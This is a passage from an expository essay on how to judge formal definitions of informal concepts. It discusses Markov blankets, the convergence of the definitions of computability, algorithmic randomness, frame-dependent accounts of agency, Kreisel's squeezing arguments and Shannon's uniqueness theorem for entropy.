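Repairs can also widen a concept. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is meant to show that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring what is going on outside. It defines "distinct" using a term from statistics, the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that contains all the information the rest of the model has about it. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size is correlated with reading ability, but once a child's age is known, shoe size no longer helps predict reading ability. Age is then a Markov blanket between the two, though not a physical boundary.

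In Friston's work from 2013 onwards, the blanket became the interface between a living thing and its environment, such as the membrane of a cell. The proposal is attractive because a cell affects its surroundings only through its membrane, but a boundary that carries every influence need not be a Markov blanket. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be warm or cold and stays the same for two days. A sensor in the wall is right 80% of the time, independently each day. A clerk indoors, who learns about the weather only from the sensor, has written down yesterday's reading. If the sensor now reads "warm", the chance that it is warm outside is 0.8. If the clerk's note also says "warm", the chance rises to 0.94, and if it says "cold", it falls to 0.5. The wall is therefore not a Markov blanket, because the note gives information about the weather beyond what the wall's present state gives,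 even though that information came through the wall.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai found that papers on the principle defined the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and that key steps in the argument relied on unstated assumptions. They gave counterexamples to the original central lemma, but did not conclude that the general idea was hopeless. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and discussed which kinds of coupling the argument allows between the inside, the blanket and the outside. Lakatos preferred this sort of repair, because the new conditions come from the steps that failed. However, fewer systems meet those conditions. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined simple linear systems in 2022 and found that the conditions held only for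 a very narrow range of parameters, and that systems meeting them lacked an asymmetry between perception and action that is usual in living things.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They separate "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning about a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries in the world. Even if the statistics succeed, someone who wants to use a blanket to say where a mind ends needs further premises. Defenders of the principle, including Maxwell Ramstead and Friston, have answered that they are not confusing their model with the world, because the principle is a scientist's description of physical systems that look as if they carried descriptions of their own. That answers the charge of confusion, but it makes the blanket part of the description again,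 so the blanket can't settle where the mind ends.

### Two questions for a repair

One test of a repair is whether it follows from a reason that somebody could have given before the counterexample appeared. The rule that faces must not have holes passes, because step 2 of Cauchy's proof depends on it, but Delta's rule about planes fails. Where there is no proof, the reason may come from the purpose of the definition. For example, Filan's worry about hidden objectives supports requiring internal search.

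The other question is whether the repaired definition gives the correct verdict on a case nobody had raised. Someone other than the theorist should choose the case, if possible, and the theorist should write down the definition's verdict before seeing what others think. The formula with tunnels and rings gives the right total for a frame cut from a single board. The 2015 definition of causation gives a clear verdict on the 11–0 vote, and people who find that verdict wrong have learned something about the definition that the antidote example did not reveal. A repair may fail this test once and still be worth keeping, but if every repair in a series fails it, that is evidence against the research programme behind them.

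## Weighing agreement between independent definitions

A definition gains support when somebody else, working separately, arrives at an equivalent one. This is called convergence. Computability is the standard example, and people who hope for an exact theory of agency often cite it.

### Four definitions of calculation

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding a method that determines, for any formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Anyone who found such a method could simply present it, but proving that none exists requires an exact account of what counts as a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method informally as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with paper and pencil could carry out in finitely many steps, without insight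 or ingenuity. Because "ingenuity" is not an exact word, this informal concept had to be replaced with an exact one.

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, had invented the λ-calculus as part of a new foundation for logic, not as a theory of calculation. In the λ-calculus everything is a function, and calculating means substituting a function's argument into its body. The number 3 becomes the instruction to apply a function three times, written λf.λx.f(f(f(x))). Adding 3 and 2 means applying a function twice and then three more times. A function on the whole numbers is λ-definable if some expression always yields the right answer after enough substitutions.

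Church had almost convinced himself that no expression could subtract 1, because nothing in the notation undoes an application. Chen (2026) recounts in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* that his student Stephen Kleene found one in 1932, at the dentist's office. The usual modern version starts with the pair (0, 0) and repeatedly replaces (a, b) with (b, b + 1). After five rounds the pair is (4, 5), and its first member is 5 − 1. Kleene went on to find that every calculable function he tried was λ-definable, and Church began to think that all calculable functions were.

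Kurt Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In lectures at Princeton in 1934, he presented the general recursive functions, which developed an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. A function is general recursive if one can derive each of its values from a finite set of equations by substituting numbers and replacing equals with equals. For example, the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 define addition. Logicians already had a simpler class, the primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. But Ackermann had described a calculable function that grows too fast to belong to this class. The general recursive functions include it, though Gödel was not convinced that they covered every possible kind of recursion.

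Alan Turing, at Cambridge, began with a person doing sums. A Turing machine reads one square of a paper tape at a time and has finitely many internal states. Its state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. To add 3 and 2, written as 111 and 11 with a blank square between them, it can write a 1 in the blank and erase the last 1. Emil Post, in New York, independently described something very similar in 1936. In his version, a worker moves along a row of boxes, marking them, erasing marks and checking whether a box is marked. Post wanted his formulation to be psychologically faithful, and he expected it to be equivalent to recursiveness.

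### How the definitions turned out to be equivalent

Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions and the general recursive functions are the same. They showed that λ-expressions can carry out the operations needed to build every recursive function, including an open-ended search for the first number that meets a condition. For the converse, they gave each λ-expression a code number. A single substitution then becomes a simple operation on numbers, and a recursive function can repeat it until the expression has turned into a numeral.

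Turing learned of Church's proposal while he was preparing his own paper, and he added a proof that his definition was equivalent too. A machine can write a λ-expression on its tape and perform the substitutions one by one. A λ-expression can encode the machine's tape, position and state, and calculate its next configuration. All these proofs work by showing that each system can imitate one step of the other and repeat this for as long as necessary.

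The equivalence of Church's and Turing's definitions is useful in practice even if neither captures the informal concept of computability. Each man proved that no method fitting his own definition solves Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. Because the two definitions pick out the same functions, the answer doesn't depend on which one is used. Chen calls this benefit coding invariance and separates it from the philosophical claim that the formal definition is correct.

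Church presented his identification of calculability with recursiveness as a definition. Post objected in 1936 that this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification", and he regarded the identification as a working hypothesis.

### Why Turing convinced Gödel

Church thought the agreement between two such different definitions strengthened the case for both. It seems not to have been enough to convince Gödel. According to Kleene, Gödel accepted Church's thesis only after he saw Turing's formulation, although one of the two definitions that Church and Kleene had proved equivalent was his own.

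Church's main argument assumed that each single step of a calculation is recursive, and concluded that the whole calculation is too. But it gave no reason why the steps must be so simple. Turing gave one by asking what a person who is calculating can do:

1. She can distinguish only finitely many symbols, and take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. (Turing's example is that nobody can see at once whether two long rows of nines are the same length.)
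2. To look at other squares, she must move her attention, and she can shift it only a limited distance at a time.
3. What she does next depends on the symbols she sees and on her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.
4. Any complicated operation breaks down into simple ones that change at most one symbol.

A machine that scans several squares at once can imitate a person computing by hand, and an ordinary Turing machine can imitate that machine. Turing answered doubts that a state of mind is like a machine's state by pointing out that the person could instead write a note of instructions after every step, which someone else could use to continue the work.

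Gödel came to regard Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, he said that Turing's computability was important largely because it was the first "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning one that doesn't depend on the formalism chosen. Provability does depend on the formalism, because for any consistent system of arithmetic, a stronger one proves something more. Computability avoids a similar problem because some Turing machines run forever and no method can sort out which ones always give an answer, so nobody can list all the computable functions. Given such a list, one could take the nth function's value at n, add 1, and get a calculable function missing from the list, as one can with the primitive recursive functions. According to Kennedy (2013), in *On formalism freeness*, Gödel's lecture also included a call for a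 similar analysis of provability and definability.

### What agreement cannot rule out

Equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong, so their agreement could reflect a shared error. The logician Georg Kreisel raised this objection in 1965 about the definitions of computability, asking, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Elliott Mendelson said more mildly that the definitions might all capture a concept related to calculability but not identical to it.

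Independent definitions can agree without capturing the intended concept. In the 1960s computer scientists studied a small programming language in which the number of times a loop runs is fixed before the loop starts. Its programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which can also be defined by equations. The agreement between these two definitions is good evidence that the class is a natural one. But it isn't the class of calculable functions, because it leaves out Ackermann's function, which is calculable.

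Computability allows several replies. One is that the Turing machine definition could be wrong only by leaving out some calculable function, since a person can follow a machine's instructions by rote and so everything a machine computes is calculable. Every calculable function that anyone has investigated has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, conceded that this doesn't settle the matter, since some genius might one day find an entirely new sort of calculation.

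Turing's analysis is a better reply because it concerns the person calculating, not the resemblance between formalisms. Others have tried to bound the informal concept between two formal ones. Turing's argument still depends on his list of the person's limits being right. Gödel later objected that the mind keeps developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. A defender of Turing can answer that a person whose methods keep developing is no longer following a fixed set of instructions, which is what "effective method" means.

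### Putting numbers on agreement

The value of agreement depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Suppose two theorists define the same word, and consider the hypothesis that there is a sharp concept behind it which both of them are tracking. Bayes' rule gives

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false).

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that a sharp concept exists is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that theorists' definitions would agree 80% of the time if it does. If they would otherwise agree only 5% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds by 16, raising them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But theorists who share training, stock examples and a favourite kind of mathematics might agree half the time even without a sharp concept. Agreement would then raise the odds only to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%.

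Disagreement is also evidence. In the case where the definitions had a 5% chance of agreeing by coincidence, disagreement would have lowered the odds to about 1 to 19, but with shared assumptions only to 1 to 10.

A third definition that agrees with the first two adds as much evidence as the second did only if its author was equally independent. If she started from the second theorist's paper and would have agreed with it whether or not it was right, her agreement adds no evidence. For the same reason, when we count the arguments that lead to expected utility, we also need to check how many of their axioms are the same ones reworded.

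One can't calculate the chance that two definitions agree by accident, but some signs suggest that it was high. A very short equivalence proof suggests that one definition is the other in new notation. Selective reporting is harder to spot. Twenty definitions form 190 pairs, and if each pair had a 5% chance of agreeing by accident, one would expect nine or ten pairs to agree. A survey that reported only those pairs would look impressive even though all the agreement was accidental.

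Computability does well on both points. The definitions look very different, and proving them equivalent took real work. Church and Post expected agreement before anyone had proved it. When Gödel rejected λ-definability, Church offered to prove that it included any even partly satisfactory definition Gödel could propose, and Gödel's next proposal could have shown him wrong. But the definitions were not fully independent, because Church, Kleene and Gödel were talking to one another in Princeton, so the agreement between their two definitions counts for less than it would between strangers'. Turing and Post provide better evidence of independence.

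### Partial agreement about randomness

The theory of algorithmic randomness tries to define what makes a single infinite sequence of coin flips random. A fair coin is equally likely to produce every sequence, yet hardly anyone would call 101010… random. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence is random if ones keep the same long-run frequency in every subsequence selected by an acceptable rule. But in 1939 Jean Ville showed that, for any list of such rules, some sequence passes the test for all of them yet has at least as many ones as zeros at every stage. With a real coin, the lead would almost certainly keep switching between ones and zeros.

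Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition counts an infinite sequence of binary digits as random if it passes every computable statistical test. A test is a procedure that, for each n, lists possible beginnings of a sequence, with a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails if, for every n, it starts with one of the beginnings listed for that n. For example, a test for whether every second digit is 0 lists, for each n, the strings of 2n digits that have 0 in every even place. There are 2ⁿ of these among 2²ⁿ strings, so their total probability is exactly 2⁻ⁿ. The sequence 101010… fails this test.

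Two other definitions pick out the same sequences. In one, a sequence is random if it cannot be compressed, meaning that no program much shorter than n digits can print its first n digits. In the other, a sequence is random if no betting strategy of a certain kind can turn a finite stake into unlimited winnings. This is real convergence, since statistics, compression and gambling are quite different starting points, but the compression definition had to be adjusted to achieve it. With ordinary programs, no infinite sequence is incompressible at every length, because a program's length itself carries a little extra information. The definitions agree if each program must mark its own end. There are independent reasons for that requirement, but the agreement would have been more impressive without the change.

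Claus-Peter Schnorr, who helped to prove these equivalences, also made the best-known objection, which is that the betting strategies that match Martin-Löf's definition need not be computable. One can only approximate their winnings from below, so a gambler might never know how much to stake. If one allows only strategies that a gambler could compute, more sequences count as random. Schnorr proposed a still weaker definition, in which the total probability of each level of a test must also be computable. All three definitions differ, and mathematicians have since found other definitions equivalent to Schnorr's.

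General recursive functions capture computability better than primitive recursive ones because anyone can calculate Ackermann's function, which is not primitive recursive. No such clear case decides between Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's definitions of randomness. Some sequences that no computable betting strategy can beat are extremely compressible. A defender of Martin-Löf would call this a clear failure of Schnorr's definition, while a defender of Schnorr can reply that nobody could ever exploit the compression. They disagree about whether "random" means "without pattern" or "impossible to exploit". The agreement on Martin-Löf's class shows that it is worth studying, but not that it is the only concept worth calling randomness.

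### Agency relative to an observer

Opinions differ about whether definitions of agency agree. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes them as conceptually not particularly controversial, while *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained in 1995 that nobody could produce a universally accepted definition. Both can be right, because most people agree that an agent perceives, acts and has goals, but disagree about how to make "has goals" exact. The 2017 paper calls its own working definition very weak, since the definition allows any goal for any agent.

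*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one can describe the same system mechanically or in terms of beliefs and goals. It describes a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, an observer's subjective probability that the system is an agent or a device.

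In a simplified example of this method, suppose an object crosses a 5-by-5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, going four squares east and then four north. A device with a random move stored for each square has a 1 in 4⁸ chance of making these eight moves, or 1 in 65,536. An agent that has one of the 25 squares as its goal and takes a random shortest path there has a 1 in 25 × 70 chance, or 1 in 1,750. The agent description is therefore about 37 times better supported. But if the observer also considers a device that goes east until it hits a wall and then north until it hits another, and gives it a 1% chance, the same path favours that device over the agent by about 17 to 1.

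*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects, and turns this definition into an algorithm that searches experimental data for agents. If somebody replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so it doesn't adapt. But a factory that tested its thermostats in such rooms would reverse the switch. Whether one finds an agent here can depend on whether the variables include the factory's choices, and the paper acknowledges that its result is relative to a choice of variables.

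Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a general argument of this. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and argue that each of them depends on a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame:

- An agent has a boundary, but one may draw it to include or exclude the stick in a person's hand.
- An agent is the source of its own actions, but this depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues found.
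- An agent has a goal, but even a broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20°, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts, but a fixed table of responses adapts if one counts any change of output, and does not if one counts only changes to the table.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say that they have neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Their examples also vary in strength. A person's weight depends on whether the stick is included, but this shows only that one must say what is being weighed, not that weight is a matter of perspective. The point about goals is more serious because it raises the problem of the twitching robot again, whose behaviour does not determine a non-trivial goal.

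Calling the choices "arbitrary", as they do, is also a bigger step. In physics, speed depends on the reference frame, but a rule converts one observer's measurements into another's. A passenger on a train and someone on the platform can each work out the speed the other measures for a trolley on the train. Nobody has yet given a similar rule for two people who draw a thermostat's boundary differently.

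### Whether this counts as convergence

Mathematicians proved that the definitions of computability pick out the same functions, but the definitions of agency don't pick out the same systems. The two robots leave a building equally well, one by following a stored list of turns and the other by searching a map. If an observer has watched them only while every door was open, Orseau and colleagues' method must give them the same probability of being an agent. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the robot with the map is an agent if it would plan a new route when its old one stopped working, and the robot with the list isn't. More observations might make the verdicts agree, but someone would have to show that.

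The definitions do agree that agency is relative to something, although not to the same thing. For Orseau and colleagues, it is relative to the observer's prior probabilities and ways of describing machines, and for Kenton and colleagues, to a set of variables. The beliefs that Virgo and colleagues assign to thermostats and doorstops also depend on an observer's choice. But we would also expect people to say "it depends on how you look at it" about a word with no sharp concept behind it, such as "crab". Suppose, again as an illustration, that theorists would agree on this 80% of the time when there is a sharp concept and 70% of the time when there isn't. Their agreement would then move odds of 1 to 4 for a sharp concept only to about 1 to 3.5.

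The authors weren't very independent either. Orseau, Legg, and most of Kenton and colleagues worked at DeepMind, and most of Abel and colleagues work at its successor, Google DeepMind. Jonathan Richens co-wrote both the 2022 and 2025 papers. The 2025 paper also takes its claim about the source of action directly from the 2022 one, so the two count as a single finding on that point. The 2025 paper doesn't cite Orseau and colleagues, which is some evidence of separate work, but it draws on Dennett, as they do. A similar result from biologists who had never read Dennett would be stronger evidence of agreement.

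A concept can be relative and still exact, as "provable in this formal system" is. "Agent relative to this frame" could become exact in the same way if somebody defined frames properly. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Several groups could test this on the same collection of systems, each looking for the frames that best predict what the systems will do in new conditions. If groups that started with different frames ended up with the same list of agents, their agreement would be much closer to the kind that Church and Turing found.

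## Trapping an informal concept between two formal ones

Formal definitions can all agree with one another and still miss the informal concept, which was Georg Kreisel's worry about computability. Ruling this out requires connecting the informal concept itself to a formal one. Kreisel did this for logical validity in 1967, and the philosopher Hartry Field later named Kreisel's method a squeezing argument.

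Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives its general form. Let I be the informal concept, and let S and N be formal conditions:

1. Everything that meets S falls under I.
2. Everything that falls under I meets N.
3. Everything that meets N also meets S.

If all three claims are true, then S, I and N apply to exactly the same things. The first two are often easy to establish. For example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. But many men are over five feet and not over seven, so claim 3 is false and "tall" stays as vague as before.

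### Validity in first-order logic

First-order logic deals with sentences built from words like "not", "and", "if", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" refer to individual things. Informally, such a sentence is valid if it is true in every structure, meaning whatever things there are and whatever its names and predicates stand for. For example, "if there is somebody whom everybody loves, then everybody loves somebody" stays true whatever relation replaces loving. The converse, "if everybody loves somebody, then there is somebody whom everybody loves", is false for the whole numbers when "is smaller than" replaces "loves", because every number is smaller than some other number but no number is larger than all of them.

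Kreisel's argument has these steps:

1. If a sentence is derivable from the usual rules of logic, it is valid. The starting points are valid, and each rule leads only from valid sentences to valid ones.
2. If a sentence is valid, it is true in all set-theoretic models. These are the structures whose members form a set, so a sentence that is true in every structure is true in them.
3. If a sentence is true in all set-theoretic models, it is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

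The conclusion needs an argument because the sets together do not form a set, so the universe of all sets is a structure but not a set-theoretic model. A sentence could conceivably be true in every set-theoretic model and false in that universe. The argument rules this out because any sentence true in every set-theoretic model is derivable, and therefore true in every structure.

The argument fails if the outer condition, N, is too weak. Suppose N required only truth in all finite structures. Step 2 would still hold, but consider the sentence "if being ahead is transitive, and nothing is ahead of itself, then something has nothing ahead of it". This is true of every finite queue but false of the whole numbers if "ahead of" means "greater than". The sentence meets N but isn't valid, so step 3 fails. Requiring truth in all structures made of whole numbers is enough, and Dean and Kurokawa (2021)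 explain in *On the methodology of informal rigour* that Kreisel credited Gödel with in effect proving this stronger version. They also report that the completeness theorem needs only weak assumptions about which sets exist, which mattered to Kreisel because the argument would be less conclusive if its theorem depended on exotic sets.

The argument does not work for second-order logic, where "every" can also refer to properties. No mechanical system of correct rules derives every valid second-order sentence, so second-order logic lacks the completeness theorem that the argument needs.

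### What the argument takes for granted

Field says the argument shows that the intuitive notion of validity coincides with the technical one. Smith objects that the intuitive notion is too unsettled for the argument to show this. "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" can't have a true premise and a false conclusion, but it is unclear whether the inference is logically valid. It is also unclear whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether a valid argument needs premises relevant to its conclusion.

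On Smith's account, people must sharpen a jumble of ideas about validity into an informal notion, such as truth in every structure, before a squeezing argument can begin. Surprisingly, that notion already has an exact boundary, although nobody has said which structures there are. Relevance logicians, who require premises to be relevant to the conclusion, could have sharpened the same jumble differently.

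Kreisel seems to have thought that less sharpening was necessary. Dean and Kurokawa show that he was concerned with validity as mathematicians had long used it, not with everyday speech, and he denied that this notion was vague before his argument. But he also accepted that other schools of mathematics might have other notions of validity. Dean and Kurokawa quote Stephen Read's related point that anyone with a preferred first-order logic and a completeness theorem for it can run a similar argument. This kind of argument therefore can't settle which logic is right.

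Kreisel's general method, which he called informal rigour, is to analyse an intuitive notion as precisely as possible, set aside its doubtful properties, and use its evident ones to settle whatever can be settled from them. In Dean and Kurokawa's reconstruction, the theorist writes down principles that connect the informal notion to precise ones, adds any others that reflection suggests, and derives consequences from them with ordinary mathematics. In a squeezing argument, the principles are steps 1 and 2, and the mathematics is step 3.

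Steps 1 and 2 therefore cannot be formally proved. *From foundations to applications* (2026) calls them philosophical or conceptual, and treats Kreisel's argument as a case where philosophy needs mathematics to reach its conclusion. Timothy Chow argued on a mailing list that only the part about precisely defined sets is mathematical. Heck (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, replied that this is so only if "mathematical" means "formal", since mathematicians proved facts about continuity long before they had a rigorous definition of it. Whatever we call these steps, we have to check them differently. A computer can check a proof of the completeness theorem, but to test step 2 we have to ask whether any sentence that people would accept as valid is false in some model.

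### Squeezing computability

Turing's analysis of a person calculating is already close to a squeezing argument. Moschovakis notes that Turing thought his arguments had to appeal to intuition and were therefore mathematically unsatisfactory, while Robin Gandy later called them an "outline of a proof".

The inner condition is easy to establish, because a person can follow a Turing machine's instructions by rote. For the outer condition, Smith's *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) rejects Turing's tape as too narrow, since people add and discard sheets of paper as they work, and instead uses a broader account that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii developed in the 1950s. In this account, symbols from a finite alphabet sit in cells, and arrows link the cells into a network of any shape. At each step, a finite list of instructions replaces one patch of the network with another and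 moves attention to a new patch. Each method must have fixed limits on the number of arrows leaving a cell, the size of a patch and the distance attention moves, but these limits can be arbitrarily large.

This condition includes methods that no person could carry out, such as one that rewrites a patch the size of a galaxy in a single step, but an outer condition only has to avoid leaving anything out. To complete the argument, we give each state of the network a code number. The code number after any given number of steps is a recursive function of the input and the number of steps. Searching for the step at which the method stops then gives the answer as a recursive function of the input, so every function computed by a method that meets the condition is recursive. Smith's argument traps the concept of a computable function but not the concept of an algorithm, because a galaxy-sized step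 and the many small steps that replace it compute the same function in different ways.

Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) state the outer condition as four postulates in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor illustrates them. At each step, it replaces the first number with the second, and the second with the remainder from dividing the first by the second. Starting from (48, 18), this gives (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6.

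- An algorithm passes through a sequence of states, each of which determines the next.
- Each state is a mathematical structure, and only its form matters. Here it makes no difference whether someone writes the numbers in Roman or Arabic numerals.
- A fixed, finite description governs every step.
- At the start, only undeniably computable operations are available. A machine with a built-in oracle for whether any equation has whole-number solutions satisfies the other three postulates but not this one.

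Dershowitz and Gurevich prove from these postulates that every numerical function an algorithm computes is recursive. They prefer the postulates to Turing's analysis partly because Turing assumed that a string of symbols can represent any data a calculation uses. But their proof does not establish that every effective method satisfies the postulates. The first postulate excludes continuous processes, random choices and interaction with the outside world. Dershowitz and Gurevich defend this exclusion by pointing out that the algorithms Church had in mind involved none of these.

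Saul Kripke instead treats a calculation as a deduction and assumes that first-order logic can express its steps. By the completeness theorem, whatever follows from the instructions then has a formal derivation, which a machine can find by searching. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) rates Turing's and Kripke's arguments far above the agreement between definitions, because these arguments justify the definition itself. The paper adapts them to feasible computation, usually defined formally as computation whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the input.

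Philosophers call a concept open-textured if its past use doesn't settle how to apply it to unforeseen cases. Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, connects this idea with Church's thesis. Before anyone had a theory of computation, "can be computed" left open whether people or machines do the computing, under which laws of physics and in how much time. Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, describes a continuing dispute about what "effective computability" means and how this affects whether the thesis can be proved. *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025) cites Gurevich's 2019 paper *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true*.

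This objection succeeds against anyone who claims to have proved something about every possible use of "computable". It is much weaker against Smith's squeezing proof, which is only about step-by-step methods that a person of fixed abilities could follow. Anyone who rejects the conclusion still learns something from the proof, because they have to say which assumption their new method violates.

A successful squeeze also doesn't settle what the concept means. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the computable functions are the recursive ones but denies that Turing machines explain what "computable" means. Turing machines work on symbols, so one must say which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose someone writes the number n with an extra mark whenever the nth program eventually stops. A machine could then "compute" whether the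 nth program stops just by reading the mark, though no method can compute this. To exclude this notation, one has to require that the notation itself be computable, which makes the explanation circular.

### An attempt on "agent"

The following attempt to squeeze "agent" is an illustration, not a published proposal. S requires a system to search explicitly over possible plans and follow the one that scores best against a goal stated inside the system. N requires the system to reach its goal in many changed environments.

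A judge can test these conditions before looking for a theorem. If steps 1 and 2 are true, everything that meets S must also meet N. But a robot that searches a badly wrong map may plan carefully yet never leave the building. Most people would call it a misinformed agent, which suggests that N is too strict. N can be loosened to count only environments where whatever guides the system is reasonably accurate. The revised conditions sort some simple systems as follows.

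| System | Searches over plans | Reaches its goal in many environments |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a good map | Yes | Yes |
| Robot with a complete list of routes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | No | Yes, if the food leaves a trail |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, unless someone rewires the heater |

The robot with the complete list escapes whenever the robot with the map does, so no theorem can show from success alone that a robot searches. N would also have to limit something like memory. If the building has 20 doors, any of which may be locked, the list needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 routes. With 300 doors, it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ routes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, while the map would need only 300 marks for locked doors.

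A limit on memory doesn't exclude the bacterium. *E. coli* swims fairly straight for a while, then tumbles and heads off in a random direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. By following this rule, it reaches food almost anywhere in a dish without comparing plans. A theorist could add environments where these simple systems fail, for example a dish with a cup-shaped barrier in front of the food for the bacterium, or a room with a cooler instead of a heater for the thermostat. Because planners also fail in some environments, the theorist would need a reason for the chosen range other than the wish to exclude bacteria and thermostats. People also disagree about whether a bacterium is an agent, so "agent" may not yet be precise enough for a squeezing argument.

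The missing theorem would have to show that any system with limited memory must search over plans to achieve every goal in a stated family, in every environment in a stated range. Richens and colleagues' theorem goes part of the way. It shows that a world model can be recovered from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, but not that the agent plans with the model. The stronger claim may also be false. Someone can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by calculating 100 × 101 ÷ 2, without adding them one by one, and a trained network might likewise have a compact way of finding good routes without searching through them.

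One could instead try to squeeze the concept of an agent's policy, much as Smith squeezes the concept of a computable function, not that of an algorithm. S would then require only that some search for some goal would produce the policy. The robot with the list would meet S, but so would the twitching robot, since every policy maximizes some utility function, so step 1 would make every system an agent. To avoid that, the theorist has to say which goals count.

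## Reading a uniqueness theorem

A uniqueness theorem proves that only one object, or one family of objects, satisfies a list of axioms. It is a good answer to the charge that a definition is ad hoc. Pearson's formula for information had three sensible properties, but so did a rival formula that disagreed with it. A uniqueness proof rules out such rivals, but the theorist still has to defend her axioms, because anyone can choose axioms to suit a formula. For example, only ρ² satisfies the axiom "The measure equals ρ²".

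Three steps help a judge to read such a theorem:

1. List the axioms, including whatever the statement of the problem takes for granted, and ask whether someone who didn't know the result would accept each of them.
2. Drop each axiom in turn and see what else then qualifies.
3. Ask whether the structure in the conclusion is really there in the system, or is only one convenient way to describe it.

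### Shannon's entropy

Claude Shannon wanted a number H that measures how uncertain someone is about which of several events will happen, given only their probabilities. He required three things of it:

- H changes continuously as the probabilities change.
- When n events are equally likely, H grows with n.
- If someone makes a choice in two stages, the uncertainty of the whole is that of the first stage plus that of each possible second stage, weighted by the chance of reaching it.

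The last requirement is the grouping axiom. Suppose a customer orders tea half the time, espresso a third of the time and a latte a sixth of the time. She could first choose between tea and coffee and then, if she wants coffee, between espresso and a latte. So

H(½, ⅓, ⅙) = H(½, ½) + ½ H(⅔, ⅓).

Shannon proved that only H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ meets all three requirements, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The proof has four steps:

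1. Let A(n) be the uncertainty of n equally likely events. A choice among eight amounts to three successive choices between two, so A(8) = 3A(2). In general, A(sᵐ) = mA(s).
2. To compare A(3) with A(2), note that 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. Since A grows with n, 10A(3) lies between 15A(2) and 16A(2), and the ratio A(3)/A(2) is between 1.5 and 1.6. Using 3¹⁰⁰ narrows this to between 1.58 and 1.59. The ratio log 3/log 2 always lies in the same interval, so the two ratios are equal. The same argument works for any two numbers, so A(n) = K log n.
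3. For unequal probabilities, imagine six equally likely tickets, three for tea, two for espresso and one for a latte. Drawing a ticket is the same as choosing a drink and then one of its tickets, so A(6) = H(½, ⅓, ⅙) + ½A(3) + ⅓A(2). This gives H(½, ⅓, ⅙) = K(log 6 − ½ log 3 − ⅓ log 2), or about 1.46 bits, and it agrees with the formula.
4. Any fractions can be treated like this, and continuity covers the remaining probabilities.

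Dropping continuity makes little difference, because the other two requirements already fix H whenever the probabilities are rational. Without the requirement that H grows with n, K could be zero or negative, but the formula would stay the same. The formula therefore depends almost entirely on the grouping axiom.

One way to weaken it is to require only that the uncertainties of two independent events add up. All the entropies named after Alfréd Rényi then qualify:

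Hₐ = (1/(1 − a)) log Σ pᵢᵃ,

for every positive a except 1. They approach Shannon's formula as a approaches 1. Averages of two Rényi entropies qualify too. Another way is to keep the two stages but weight each second stage by pᑫ instead of p. This leads to the Tsallis entropies, (1 − Σ pᵢᑫ)/(q − 1). With q = 2, the Tsallis entropy is the chance that two independent draws differ. It is ½ for one fair coin and ¾ for two, so it doesn't add up even for independent events.

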